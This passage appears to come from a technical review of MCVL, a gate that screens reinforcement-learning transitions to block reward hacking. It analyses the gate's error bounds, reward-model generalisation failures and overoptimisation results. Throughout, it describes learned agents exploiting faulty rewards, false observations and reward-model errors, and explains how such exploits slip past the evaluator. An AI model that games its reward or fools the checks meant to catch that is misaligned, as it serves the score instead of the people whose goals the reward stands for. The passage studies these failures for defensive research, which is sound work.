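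The value-function term also requires ε_Q to cover the prediction error for both π⁺ and π⁰. An action's true value depends on the policy that follows it, so it differs between the two, but MCVL scores both with the same frozen value function. If π⁰ would earn 10 after a given state and action and π⁺ would earn −10, any single prediction is wrong by at least 10 for one of them, so ε_Q must be at least 10. A more harmful hack would require a larger ε_Q.

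In the worked example, ε_Q = 3 implies that these two futures differ by at most 6. If both copies begin with the same action, the assumption therefore already limits a hack's harm to 6, and the guarantee of rejection at n = 1 adds almost no protection because it covers only hacks whose harm exceeds 5.8. At n = 30, it covers hacks whose harm exceeds 2.9. Long runs help partly because they give less weight to a number that cannot be right for both policies.

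Opryshko and colleagues did not measure ε in their seven tasks. MCVL's success in those tasks shows that its evaluator usually ranked the policies correctly, but ε may still have been too large for the theorem to explain that success.

### When shared errors cancel

The gate compares scores, so only the difference between their errors matters. Write e(π) = Ĵ(π) − J*(π) for the evaluator's error on a policy. Then

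Ĵ(π⁺) − Ĵ(π⁰) = [J*(π⁺) − J*(π⁰)] + [e(π⁺) − e(π⁰)].

If π⁺ is truly worse than π⁰ by d, MCVL accepts it only if e(π⁺) − e(π⁰) is at least d. If π⁺ is truly better by d, MCVL rejects it only if e(π⁰) − e(π⁺) exceeds d. The factor of 2 in 2ε comes from the worst case, in which one policy's score is ε too high and the other's is ε too low.

Opryshko and colleagues argue that the real margin is probably much smaller than 2ε. The two scores share an evaluator, starting states and a transition model, so they expect the two errors to be positively correlated and to "largely cancel". Whether this happens depends on where the policies go. Over a long run, when the value function's term is negligible,

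e(π⁺) − e(π⁰) = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ [μ⁺(s, a) − μ⁰(s, a)] · [R̂(s, a) − R*(s, a)],

where μ⁺ and μ⁰ are the occupancy measures of the two policies and the sum runs over all states and actions. An error in a state that both policies visit equally often disappears. An error in a state that only one of them visits counts in full.

The Box Moving example from the previous section shows how little the cells visited by the two policies may overlap. Over 30 steps, the discount weights add up to 15.7. The policy without the new transition puts all of this weight on up-arrows. The hacking policy, in its simplified form, puts about 8.1 on the faulty tile and 7.7 on a down-arrow. An error that adds the same amount to every cell cancels when the policies' returns are compared, but an error on the faulty tile doesn't, because only the hacking policy visits it.

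The bound is still very conservative in this example. The true gap over the 30 steps is about 23.4. Without the value function's term, the bound guarantees a rejection only if ε_R is below about 0.74, but the gate actually rejects the hack as long as the reward model overrates the tile by less than 2.9. The extra margin exists because the bound allows for the maximum error in every cell at every step, while the example confines the error to a single cell, which the hacking policy visits every other step. It does not come from errors cancelling. If the reward model also underrated the up-arrows by 0.2, the two errors would add up, and overrating the tile by 2.5 would be enough to let the hack through.

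Research on comparing policies supports the idea that errors can cancel, but only under certain conditions. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) estimates the difference between two recommendation policies from logged data, and finds that this difference often has a much lower variance than the separate estimates if those estimates have positive covariance. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so unrelated errors do not cancel. This argument concerns random error, whereas a reward model that overrates a tile does so in every run, and averaging more runs does not remove that bias.

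*Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker et al., 2024) examines how much data a learner needs to find the best policy in a given set. In one example, two policies behave identically except in two states that the agent reaches with a probability of at most 3p, for some small p. The quantity that determines how much reward data the learner needs is at least 1 if it evaluates each policy separately, but at most 15p² if it estimates only the difference between them, or 0.0015 for p = 0.01. The learner must still find out how often the agent reaches each of the two states. MCVL's experiments avoided this step because the simulator supplied the true dynamics.

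The saving, however, comes from collecting data in the states where the policies differ. MCVL's seed data cover ordinary behaviour well, where errors would mostly cancel anyway, but leave out the states that only a hacking policy visits. Errors therefore cancel least when one copy stays in familiar states and the other enters unfamiliar ones, which is the comparison the gate is meant to make.

Longer forecasts widen the true gap between the two policies, but they also lead the policies into different states, where fewer of the reward model's errors cancel. The wider gap clearly mattered more in the Box Moving tests. The balance may differ where the reward model is less reliable in unfamiliar states.

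One of the paper's additional tests shows the limits of a shared evaluator. Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, which was a purely visual change. The predicted rewards became badly wrong, and MCVL detected hacks less consistently. Both copies ran in the altered environment, but the errors in their predicted rewards evidently did not cancel enough to preserve the ranking.

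### Loss over many accepted updates

The 2ε bound applies to one comparison between two forecasts. Training involves thousands of transitions, and the proposition does not bound the total loss from accepting many of them. Opryshko and colleagues do not discuss this limitation.

The losses would not add up if the evaluator never changed and each accepted forecast became the baseline for the next comparison. The score could then never fall, so the last policy would score at least as high as the first. If the evaluator were ε-accurate for both policies, the total loss of intended return would be at most 2ε, no matter how many updates came between them.

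MCVL meets neither condition. After accepting a transition, the live agent takes one ordinary training step instead of adopting the forecast policy that passed the comparison, so the next baseline may be worse than that policy. The reward model and value function also keep learning, and a later evaluator may accept behaviour that an earlier one would have rejected. Each comparison can therefore allow a new loss of up to 2ε. With a threshold of 2.9, seven such losses would add up to more than 20, the whole return of a policy that earns 1 at every step. This is a worst case, and MCVL performed close to the Oracle in the tested tasks, so losses did not build up this way there.

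*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) also shows the difference between a fixed and a changing standard, by extending the earlier theory of self-modifying agents to imperfect ones. In its model, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a fixed utility function with an error of up to ε at each step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and this bound does not grow with time. For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 2.0, the same value that MCVL's threshold approaches in very long runs.

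An agent with an exact utility function that optimises imperfectly can do much worse. If its return can fall short of the best available by ε at the start, its possible loss at step t is ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum return of 1/(1 − γ). With the same numbers, the agent could lose that maximum by step 118. The possible loss grows because a large loss far in the future is discounted to a small one at the start, so the agent can choose a modification that leads to it without exceeding the initial shortfall of ε.

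Neither limit applies directly to MCVL, which screens data rather than choosing its own modifications. But the favourable result depends on a fixed utility function and perfect optimisation, both of which MCVL lacks. Tětek and colleagues stress that their exponential bound is a worst case and that real agents may do better.

### How the evaluator and its data depend on each other

Opryshko and colleagues point out that successful filtering keeps hacking transitions out of the buffer, which helps the evaluator stay accurate and continue to filter successfully. This loop can maintain accurate filtering once it exists, but the seed dataset has to establish it. In Box Moving, 300 steps of pretraining in the Safe version were enough for MCVL to avoid the hack in all ten random seeds. Without pretraining, it behaved like the base learner.

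The same loop can preserve a mistake. If MCVL wrongly accepts one press of the faulty tile, the reward model starts to learn the +5. Once the predicted reward exceeds about 2.9, further presses pass the full check, and once it is within δ of 5, MCVL stops checking them.

Wrong rejections can persist as well. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, studied learners that see outcomes only for the cases they accept, such as a bank that learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. They proved that a learner that simply refits its model to the accepted cases may never correct a wrong rejection. In their example, one type of applicant has nothing in common with the others, so data on the others don't help estimate its value. Its true value is just above the cutoff, but noise in the initial data can put the estimate below it.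 The learner then rejects every later applicant of this type and never corrects the estimate.

MCVL, by contrast, receives the observed reward before deciding whether to accept a transition. But it discards the transitions it rejects, so the reward model cannot learn from them. If the evaluator wrongly scores some useful behaviour low, accepted data correct the error only if they happen to change the predictions for that behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated initial evaluator can "entrench bad preferences".

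Jiang and colleagues' proposed remedy is to accept uncertain cases more readily, so that the learner gathers data on them. This suits a bank that can afford some bad loans. In MCVL, it would favour transitions from unfamiliar states, where hacks are likely, and an accepted hack would damage the standard for later decisions.

Labels from outside the loop can also correct the evaluator. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the whole RLHF process four times. In each round, the current policy produced new responses, a large reward model compared them in place of human raters, and a much smaller reward model was trained on the comparisons. Overoptimisation, in which the policy keeps raising the proxy after the intended reward has stopped rising, tended to decrease from round to round. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better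 than the alternatives.

Every version still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first three. Correcting the reward model also did not always repair the policy. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, while policies that kept their earlier training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. MCVL's agent keeps its earlier training throughout, and its only new labels are observed rewards, which include the faulty ones the gate is supposed to keep out.

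## Which failures of generalisation matter

MCVL's gate uses only the order of two scores, so an error in the evaluator matters only when it reverses that order. An evaluator can be wrong by a large amount and still lead MCVL to the right decision every time.

### Errors that leave the order unchanged

Suppose a reward model adds the same constant c to the reward of every state and action. Every policy's n-step score then rises by c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With c = 0.5, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the scores of both policies being compared rise by about 7.9, so the decision stays the same. However, if c exceeded the mismatch threshold δ, ordinary transitions would also trigger full checks, increasing computing time.

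The offset is harmless only if both runs have the same number of steps. For example, suppose an agent loses 1 at each step and gains 50 at a goal, where the episode ends. Without discounting, a five-step route earns 45 and a nine-step route earns 41. If the reward model adds 2 to every step, the totals become 55 and 59, so the slower route scores higher.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the order of returns. In MCVL, however, the score combines predicted rewards with a separately trained value function, so the order of scores is sure to be preserved only if the value function is rescaled by the same factor or the run is long enough to make its term negligible. In RLHF, rescaling changes the result because training subtracts a KL penalty from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling the scores has the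 same effect as halving the penalty's weight β. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, β is 1 and the scores differ by 1. The best policy then gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and doubling the scores raises this to 88%. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious harmless error. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a run, the terms in the middle cancel, and the total change is

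γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

MCVL starts both copies from the same states, so Φ(s₀) has no effect on the comparison. The other term, which depends on the final state, has a weight of about 0.21 in the 30-step gridworld runs, so it can still matter if the two runs end in states with very different values of Φ. In the 1,000-step robot runs, its weight is close to zero. When RLHF treats a whole response as one action, shaping adds a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it cannot change the comparison between two answers to that prompt.

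*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the order in which the intended reward ranks outputs. Preserving that order is enough for best-of-N sampling, which picks a single output, but not for comparing policies, whose returns are sums of rewards. Suppose three states have intended rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the reward model predicts 0, 2 and 3. The order is right, but a policy that alternates between the first and last states earns an average intended reward of 1.5 per step, while one that stays in the middle state earns 1. The model predicts 1.5 and 2, so it ranks the worse policy first.

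### Overrating a hack and underrating an improvement

The direction of an error matters as much as its size. In the following example, the copy trained without the new transition has an intended return of 10, and the evaluator scores it correctly.

| Copy trained with the transition | Intended return | Evaluator's error | Score | MCVL's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 6 | +5 | 11 | Accepts, a loss of 4 |
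| Hack | 6 | −5 | 1 | Rejects |
| Improvement | 14 | −5 | 9 | Rejects, a missed gain of 4 |
| Improvement | 14 | +5 | 19 | Accepts |

The error is 5 in every row, but only two of the decisions are wrong. The 2ε threshold is 10, so the guarantee covers none of these cases.

Rejecting an improvement and accepting a hack do equal harm here, but accepting a hack is usually worse. An agent that rejects an improvement keeps a policy that earns 10. If it accepts a hack, there is no such lower limit on what it earns, and data from the hack are then used to train the evaluator. Optimisation also tends to select behaviour that the evaluator overrates. An evaluator that gives low scores to everything unfamiliar would therefore be safer, but the agent would learn little that is new.

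Opryshko and colleagues tested an extreme form of this caution in Box Moving. One variant discarded every transition whose observed reward differed from the predicted reward by at least δ, without forecasting the transition's effect. This removed useful experience along with the hacks, and the variant failed to reach the best performance.

Wang and colleagues classify hacks by what the policy exploits: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the evaluator, or the tools and sensors around it. For a defence that depends on an evaluator, it is more useful to classify hacks by why the score was wrong, because the cause determines what would correct the error. For example, more varied data can help if the input was unfamiliar, but not if a sensor gave a false reading.

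### Unfamiliar inputs

In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path to the goal crosses a punishment cell. In the Safe version, the supervisor is always present, so crossing is always punished. In the Full version, the supervisor is absent half the time and crossing then goes unpunished, although the intended reward still penalises it. The reward model therefore has to predict the penalty when the supervisor is absent, a situation that its seed data do not contain. In the standard task, it did this well enough for MCVL to match the Oracle.

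With ten supervisors instead of one, the predictions were no longer good enough for reliable detection. Opryshko and colleagues report that the networks adapted poorly to the change. A likely reason is the input format, a list of zeros and ones that records which objects are in which cells of the grid. If an input has the same value throughout training, the network gets no evidence about how its output should change when that input does, so the effect of a change depends largely on arbitrary weights. With ten supervisors, many more such inputs can change at once.

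A second test removed two walls after training in the Safe version. This opened a shorter route around the punishment cell, although crossing the cell was still faster. The gate now had to accept the new safe route and reject the one through the cell. The agent learned a better policy that avoided the cell, but MCVL again rejected hacks less reliably. Opryshko and colleagues attribute this to the greater difference between the Safe and Full versions. They report learning curves for both tests but no detection rates, so the results show that the gate gets worse as inputs become less familiar, but not how quickly.

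The standard task also shows that the harm from an error depends on how a defence uses the reward model. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the gate and trained the agent directly on the frozen pretrained reward model, its intended performance collapsed, and nine of the ten seeds ended below the worst Oracle seed. MCVL, with the same pretraining, stayed at the Oracle's level. The comparison is inexact because MCVL's reward model kept learning from accepted transitions. Even so, a reward model too inaccurate to train on directly was evidently a good enough starting point for comparing two forecasts.

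### Features that match the intended reward only in training

A reward model can also fail because two explanations fit its data equally well. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent may learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the true cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for the same mistake in a reward model. More data of the same kind cannot correct this mistake, because the two features still coincide.

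In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this problem in rewards learned from preferences. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they generated 52,326 pairwise preferences from a known true reward. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

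| Task | Accuracy on test preferences | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

A gate that used these reward models to compare the two policies would select the wrong one in all three tasks, although the models predicted at least 92% of the test preferences correctly.

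In the Feeding task, the reward model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. If x is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it, a reward based on absolute distance is −|x| and one based on signed distance is −x. The two are equal when x is positive, and most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. At x = −0.3, however, the absolute-distance reward is −0.3 and the signed-distance reward is +0.3, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

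In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it also gave slightly more reward for higher joint speeds, which correlated weakly with success in the training data. If, hypothetically, the model added 0.05 to the reward per unit of speed, it would add 0.25 at a speed of 5 but 2.5 at a speed of 50. An error that is negligible on the training data can therefore dominate the score once the policy reaches much higher speeds. Removing the irrelevant features from the model's input greatly improved the policy.

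Noisy preferences made the problem worse without reducing test accuracy. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also used EPIC to measure how far each model was from the true reward. EPIC ignores differences in shaping and scale, and its result depends on the set of transitions chosen for the comparison. Models that learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those that learned from clean ones on the training transitions, but further from it on the transitions that the trained policies visited.

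These were small networks in simulated tasks, but recent tests of language-model reward models find similar errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading a public benchmark. They selected questions for which a model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored agreement with the user above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Accuracy also fell, by 22.6% on average, when a correct answer began with the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

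Attempts to remove one bias from a reward model can introduce the opposite bias, as results for length show. Fein and colleagues compared reward models' scores for wrong answers to school mathematics problems with their scores for short and long versions of correct answers. The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models' scores varied widely with length in mathematical reasoning, with a marked bias against longer answers.

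Some of these features are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that corresponded to length or hedging, and subtracting it reduced the bias with little loss of accuracy. The same method could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or doing other damage, because the models represented agreement and useful information in much the same way.

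Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, report a more extreme case. They trained a standard reward model on pairs of answers from different language models, where GPT-4o had chosen the better answer in each pair. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the reward model identified the better answer in 91.9% of easy cases but only 13.6% of hard ones. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was systematically wrong on the hard cases. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to training pairs that differ in length, formatting and style as well as quality. Their method, which includes pairs that differ only by small edits, raised accuracy on hard cases to 32.2%, still below chance.

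Correcting for one feature can also shift a policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model using a good reward model, both with and without a length penalty. At the highest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the loss of accuracy. The paper suggests that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as more confident.

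They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule out this outcome. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, but different reference policies. The correction succeeds in one case and lowers the true reward in another. Every score computed from the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of each response. Whether an error matters therefore depends on which responses the trained policy produces.

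### A flaw already present in the training rewards

In CoastRunners, the boat race in which an agent circled to collect boosts, the misleading reward can be present from the start. Boats that follow the course also pass boosts, so a seed dataset without any circling could still teach the reward model that boosts are valuable. The reward model would then reward circling because it had generalised correctly from a mistaken belief about boosts.

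Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a circling boat collects a boost worth 1 every fourth step, while a racing boat collects one every tenth step and earns another 20 for finishing at step 100. With γ = 0.95, the discounted return is about 4.6 for circling and 1.7 for racing, so an evaluator that predicts every observed reward exactly will still rate circling higher.

This differs from Box Moving, where the faulty tile is absent from the seed data and the reward model can score the hack using what it learned elsewhere. In CoastRunners, neither more data nor a closer fit would help, because the labels are wrong. Opryshko and colleagues trace the failure to incorrect reward shaping and recommend combining MCVL with better reward design, including potential-based shaping. If a boat's reward for progress were the change in a potential Φ that rises along the course, then without discounting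 it would gain nothing from a full circle, because it would return to the same value of Φ.

### False observations and wrong dynamics

The bucket in Tomato Watering creates a different problem, because it makes dry tomatoes look watered. Even a reward model that has correctly learned to value watered tomatoes will give this false observation a high score. Its prediction may even be close enough to the observed reward that the transition skips the full check.

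With the transition model that tracks the real tomatoes, the hacking copy still goes to the bucket during the scoring runs, but the reward model receives a state in which the tomatoes dry out. Opryshko and colleagues compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows their physical location.

An agent trained on the frozen reward model without a gate exploited the bucket. Its observed return rose well above anything that real watering could achieve, while its true performance dropped. This suggests that the reward model overrated the false picture. The comparison does not show how much the gate contributed because, as Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge, the agent without a gate also lacked the special transition model.

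A learned transition model would not necessarily supply the missing facts. A model trained only on the Safe version might predict that tomatoes keep drying while the agent stands in the bucket, but only because its training data did not include the illusion. If it continued to train on the agent's observations in the Full version, it would learn to predict the illusion instead.

Missing observations can distort the reward model. In a separate Feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the robot and the reward model. The reward model put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and the robot brought the spoon close but spilled the food. Its success rate was 4%, against 97% when the reward model could observe everything relevant. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited observations, so the failure came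 from the reward model, which had too little information to learn what the task was.

Ordinary errors in the transition model can also reverse a comparison. Suppose that in Rocks and Diamonds both copies put a diamond in the goal area, and the hacking copy then adds a rock. If the model wrongly predicts that the rock stops short of the goal, the two copies receive the same score, and MCVL accepts ties. The error does not cancel, even though both copies use the same model, because only the hacking copy pushes the rock.

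### Benefits that arrive after the scoring run

A scoring run can end before a good policy has earned its reward, as happened with the short runs in MCVL's preliminary experiments. Suppose one policy stays where it is and earns 0.3 at every step, while another earns nothing for ten steps and then 1 at every step. With γ = 0.95, the predicted rewards over ten steps total 2.4 for the first policy and 0 for the second. Over 30 steps they total 4.7 and 7.7, with the second policy moving ahead at step 17.

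An accurate value function would prevent the mistake at any length. After ten steps, it would predict a further return of 6 for the first policy and 20 for the second, bringing their total scores to 6.0 and 12.0 after discounting. But MCVL's value function was trained on earlier behaviour, which may never have produced the delayed reward.

A simulated run can also miss harm that occurs after it ends. A hack that damages something at step 40 looks harmless in a 30-step run unless the value function predicts the damage. Extending the run helps only if the transition model stays accurate that far ahead.

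### Reward models that fail to train a new policy

A reward model can appear to work because the policy trained alongside it never visits the states where the model is wrong. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing a learned reward and using it to train a new policy from scratch. It calls the original policy the sampler, because that policy's behaviour supplies the examples for preference labelling, and the new policy the relearner. An earlier study of Atari games had included the same test, but only briefly.

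McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment in HalfCheetah with its ordinary reward, which depends on forward speed and effort. They used this as the true reward to generate 2,000 preferences between pairs of 50-step segments. They trained the sampler for between 1 million and 8 million steps in total, keeping the number of preferences fixed. For each amount of training, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each.

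More training produced better samplers but worse relearners, as measured by the true reward. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most of the labelled segments showed high-reward behaviour. With 1 million steps, the segments covered poor and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that the reward model trained on mostly good segments gave little guidance on how to get from poor to good running. The sampler had already made that transition, but a relearner starts with random movements.

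A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms, with reward for staying in the inner one. The sampler usually stayed inside, so the preference data contained little information about the outer room. Across 20 seeds, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. The reward models had sometimes assigned very high rewards to places in the outer room, and the relearners went there. Averaging five reward models lowered these peaks, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' performance hardly changed, so evaluating only the samplers would not have shown the difference.

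In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, longer sampler training did not noticeably harm the relearners, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew after 400,000 steps. The additional error was therefore largely harmless for that task. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments are simple and that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale.

Later evidence from language models is less direct, but it also shows that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy it trains. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Malik and colleagues, in which reward models with high benchmark scores could fail when the policy came from a different family of base models. They also cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, in which the reward model with the highest benchmark score trained the weakest policy. Writing style may be part of the explanation. Fein and colleagues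 found that all five of their reward models systematically scored text typical of particular language models higher or lower. The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

MCVL's forecasts start from a copy of the live agent, so they resemble continued training of the sampler more than training from scratch. The same problem could still arise if the seed dataset contains too little poor behaviour. The random movements used in the robot tasks include plenty of it. Human demonstrations, which Opryshko and colleagues suggest as an alternative, would be mostly good behaviour, much like the segments from HalfCheetah's best samplers, and might leave the evaluator with little basis for scoring a policy that behaves differently.

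## How optimisation finds the errors

Some relearners in the two-room gridworld went to places the reward model overrated. Their training reinforced a high score in the same way whether it came from good behaviour or from an error in the reward model. A search for the highest score therefore tends to select overestimates, even if the reward model is right on average.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

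Suppose a reward model scores ten equally good answers, and each score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the others. Over many answers, the errors average out to about zero. But best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring answer, so with N = 10 it returns an overrated one unless all ten are underrated, which happens in about one batch in 1,000.

Real answers also differ in quality. An answer's score is U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the reward model's error. If V and X are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they are interchangeable, so on average each makes up half of any given score. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 2.

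| Answers to choose from | Average top score | True quality of the chosen answer | Error in its score | Quality with an error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Although half of the top score is error, choosing the top-scoring answer still achieves about 71% of the gain possible with an error-free scorer. Halving every score would make the scores right on average, but the same answer would still score highest, so the gain would stay at about 71%.

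If quality (V) and error (X) have different spreads, the share of the score that comes from true quality is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this rule for normal variables in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When the error spread is twice the quality spread, the share falls to one fifth, so the best of 1,000 answers scores about 7.2 but has a quality of only about 1.4. Under this rule, stronger selection widens the gap between score and true quality, but true quality still rises.

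A gate that compares two policies also picks the one with the higher score, but it has only two candidates. In the equal-spread model, if the errors on the two policies are independent, the chosen policy's average error is about 0.4, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000. MCVL also trains its agent on observed rewards, so the agent doesn't directly search for behaviour that the evaluator overrates. An agent that trains on a reward model's predictions does search directly for behaviour that the model overrates, and it searches among far more than two candidates.

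### Training on a frozen reward model

Opryshko and colleagues tested such an agent, the baseline without a gate from earlier sections. Its reward model is frozen after pretraining, while the policy and value function keep learning and every transition enters the buffer. The reward model has to be frozen because it would otherwise learn the faulty rewards, and the agent would end up like the unprotected base learner.

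This agent matched the Oracle in five tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. In those tasks, either the reward model had few harmful errors or the agent rarely found them. Opryshko and colleagues conclude that a reward model fitted to the pretraining data is often sufficient by itself.

In Absent Supervisor, the agent's true performance collapsed and its observed return also stayed low, so it was evidently pursuing predicted rewards that matched neither the observed reward nor the intended one, rather than the hack that attracts the base learner. The other exception, Tomato Watering, cannot isolate the gate's effect because only MCVL had the transition model that tracks the real tomatoes.

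In one of the ten Ant seeds, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model until its predicted return was far above any true return the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. The average for Ant barely changed because only one seed was affected. Across all seeds, the observed return was about 2.7 times MCVL's, and the predicted return followed the inflated observed return instead of the true performance.

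Opryshko and colleagues also counted the seeds that finished below the worst Oracle seed. In Ant, three did so without the gate and two with it. In HalfCheetah, three did so without the gate and one with it. With ten seeds, differences this small could be due to chance. Opryshko and colleagues expect the gate to matter more where a small pretraining set cannot capture the intended reward, but only Absent Supervisor tests this cleanly.

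### Errors with heavy tails

If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare, so a very high score usually requires some real quality too. This is not true if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x of at least 1, while quality keeps its normal distribution. If a system accepts only answers that score at least 10, their average quality is about 0.3. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers the average to about 0.03. An error above 100 occurs once in a million answers, but a quality anywhere near 100 essentially never occurs, so almost every accepted answer has ordinary quality and a very large error. If the errors were instead normal, with the same spread as quality, the average quality would be about 5 at the first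 threshold and 50 at the second.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as the reward threshold for accepting an answer rises, the average quality of accepted answers returns to the average before any selection, provided that error and quality are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

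A KL penalty does not rule out a policy that scores much higher with almost no change in true return. Suppose the reference policy's score exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A new policy behaves the same way, except that it scores above 1,000 in 1% of cases instead of one in a billion. This raises the average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Another policy, which scores above a million in one case in 100,000, gains the same 15 at a divergence of about 0.0003. Both policies almost always behave like the reference policy, so their true return hardly changes unless quality also has a heavy tail.

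Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can exceed any target average score while staying within any positive limit on divergence. They note that a KL penalty on occupancy measures has the same weakness. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to let both the score and the divergence grow. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. In those cases, once the score is large, making a rare hack more extreme raises the average with less added divergence than improving ordinary answers would.

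A bounded reward prevents this failure, but the bound can make the reward differ from the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses if a cap kept its reward from reflecting them.

The result is much better if both error and quality have light tails, the two are independent, and quality has no upper limit. In that case, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. But independence is a demanding condition. In one of their examples, quality is normal, and only answers with a quality between −1 and 1 have errors. Those errors average zero at every level of quality and have a light tail. Very high scores still come almost entirely from these mediocre answers, so strong selection cannot raise average quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selected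 answers actually concentrate near 1.)

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 sequences from a chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 random sequences were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35. Best-of-N sampling from about 1.7 million answers would have the same divergence. However, a search cannot cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light tail in the scores suggests but does not prove a light tail in the errors.

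### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that more optimisation does not keep helping, as it would if reward-model errors had light tails and were independent of quality. To measure the "gold" reward cheaply, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then used them to guide best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning on GPT-3-series language models.

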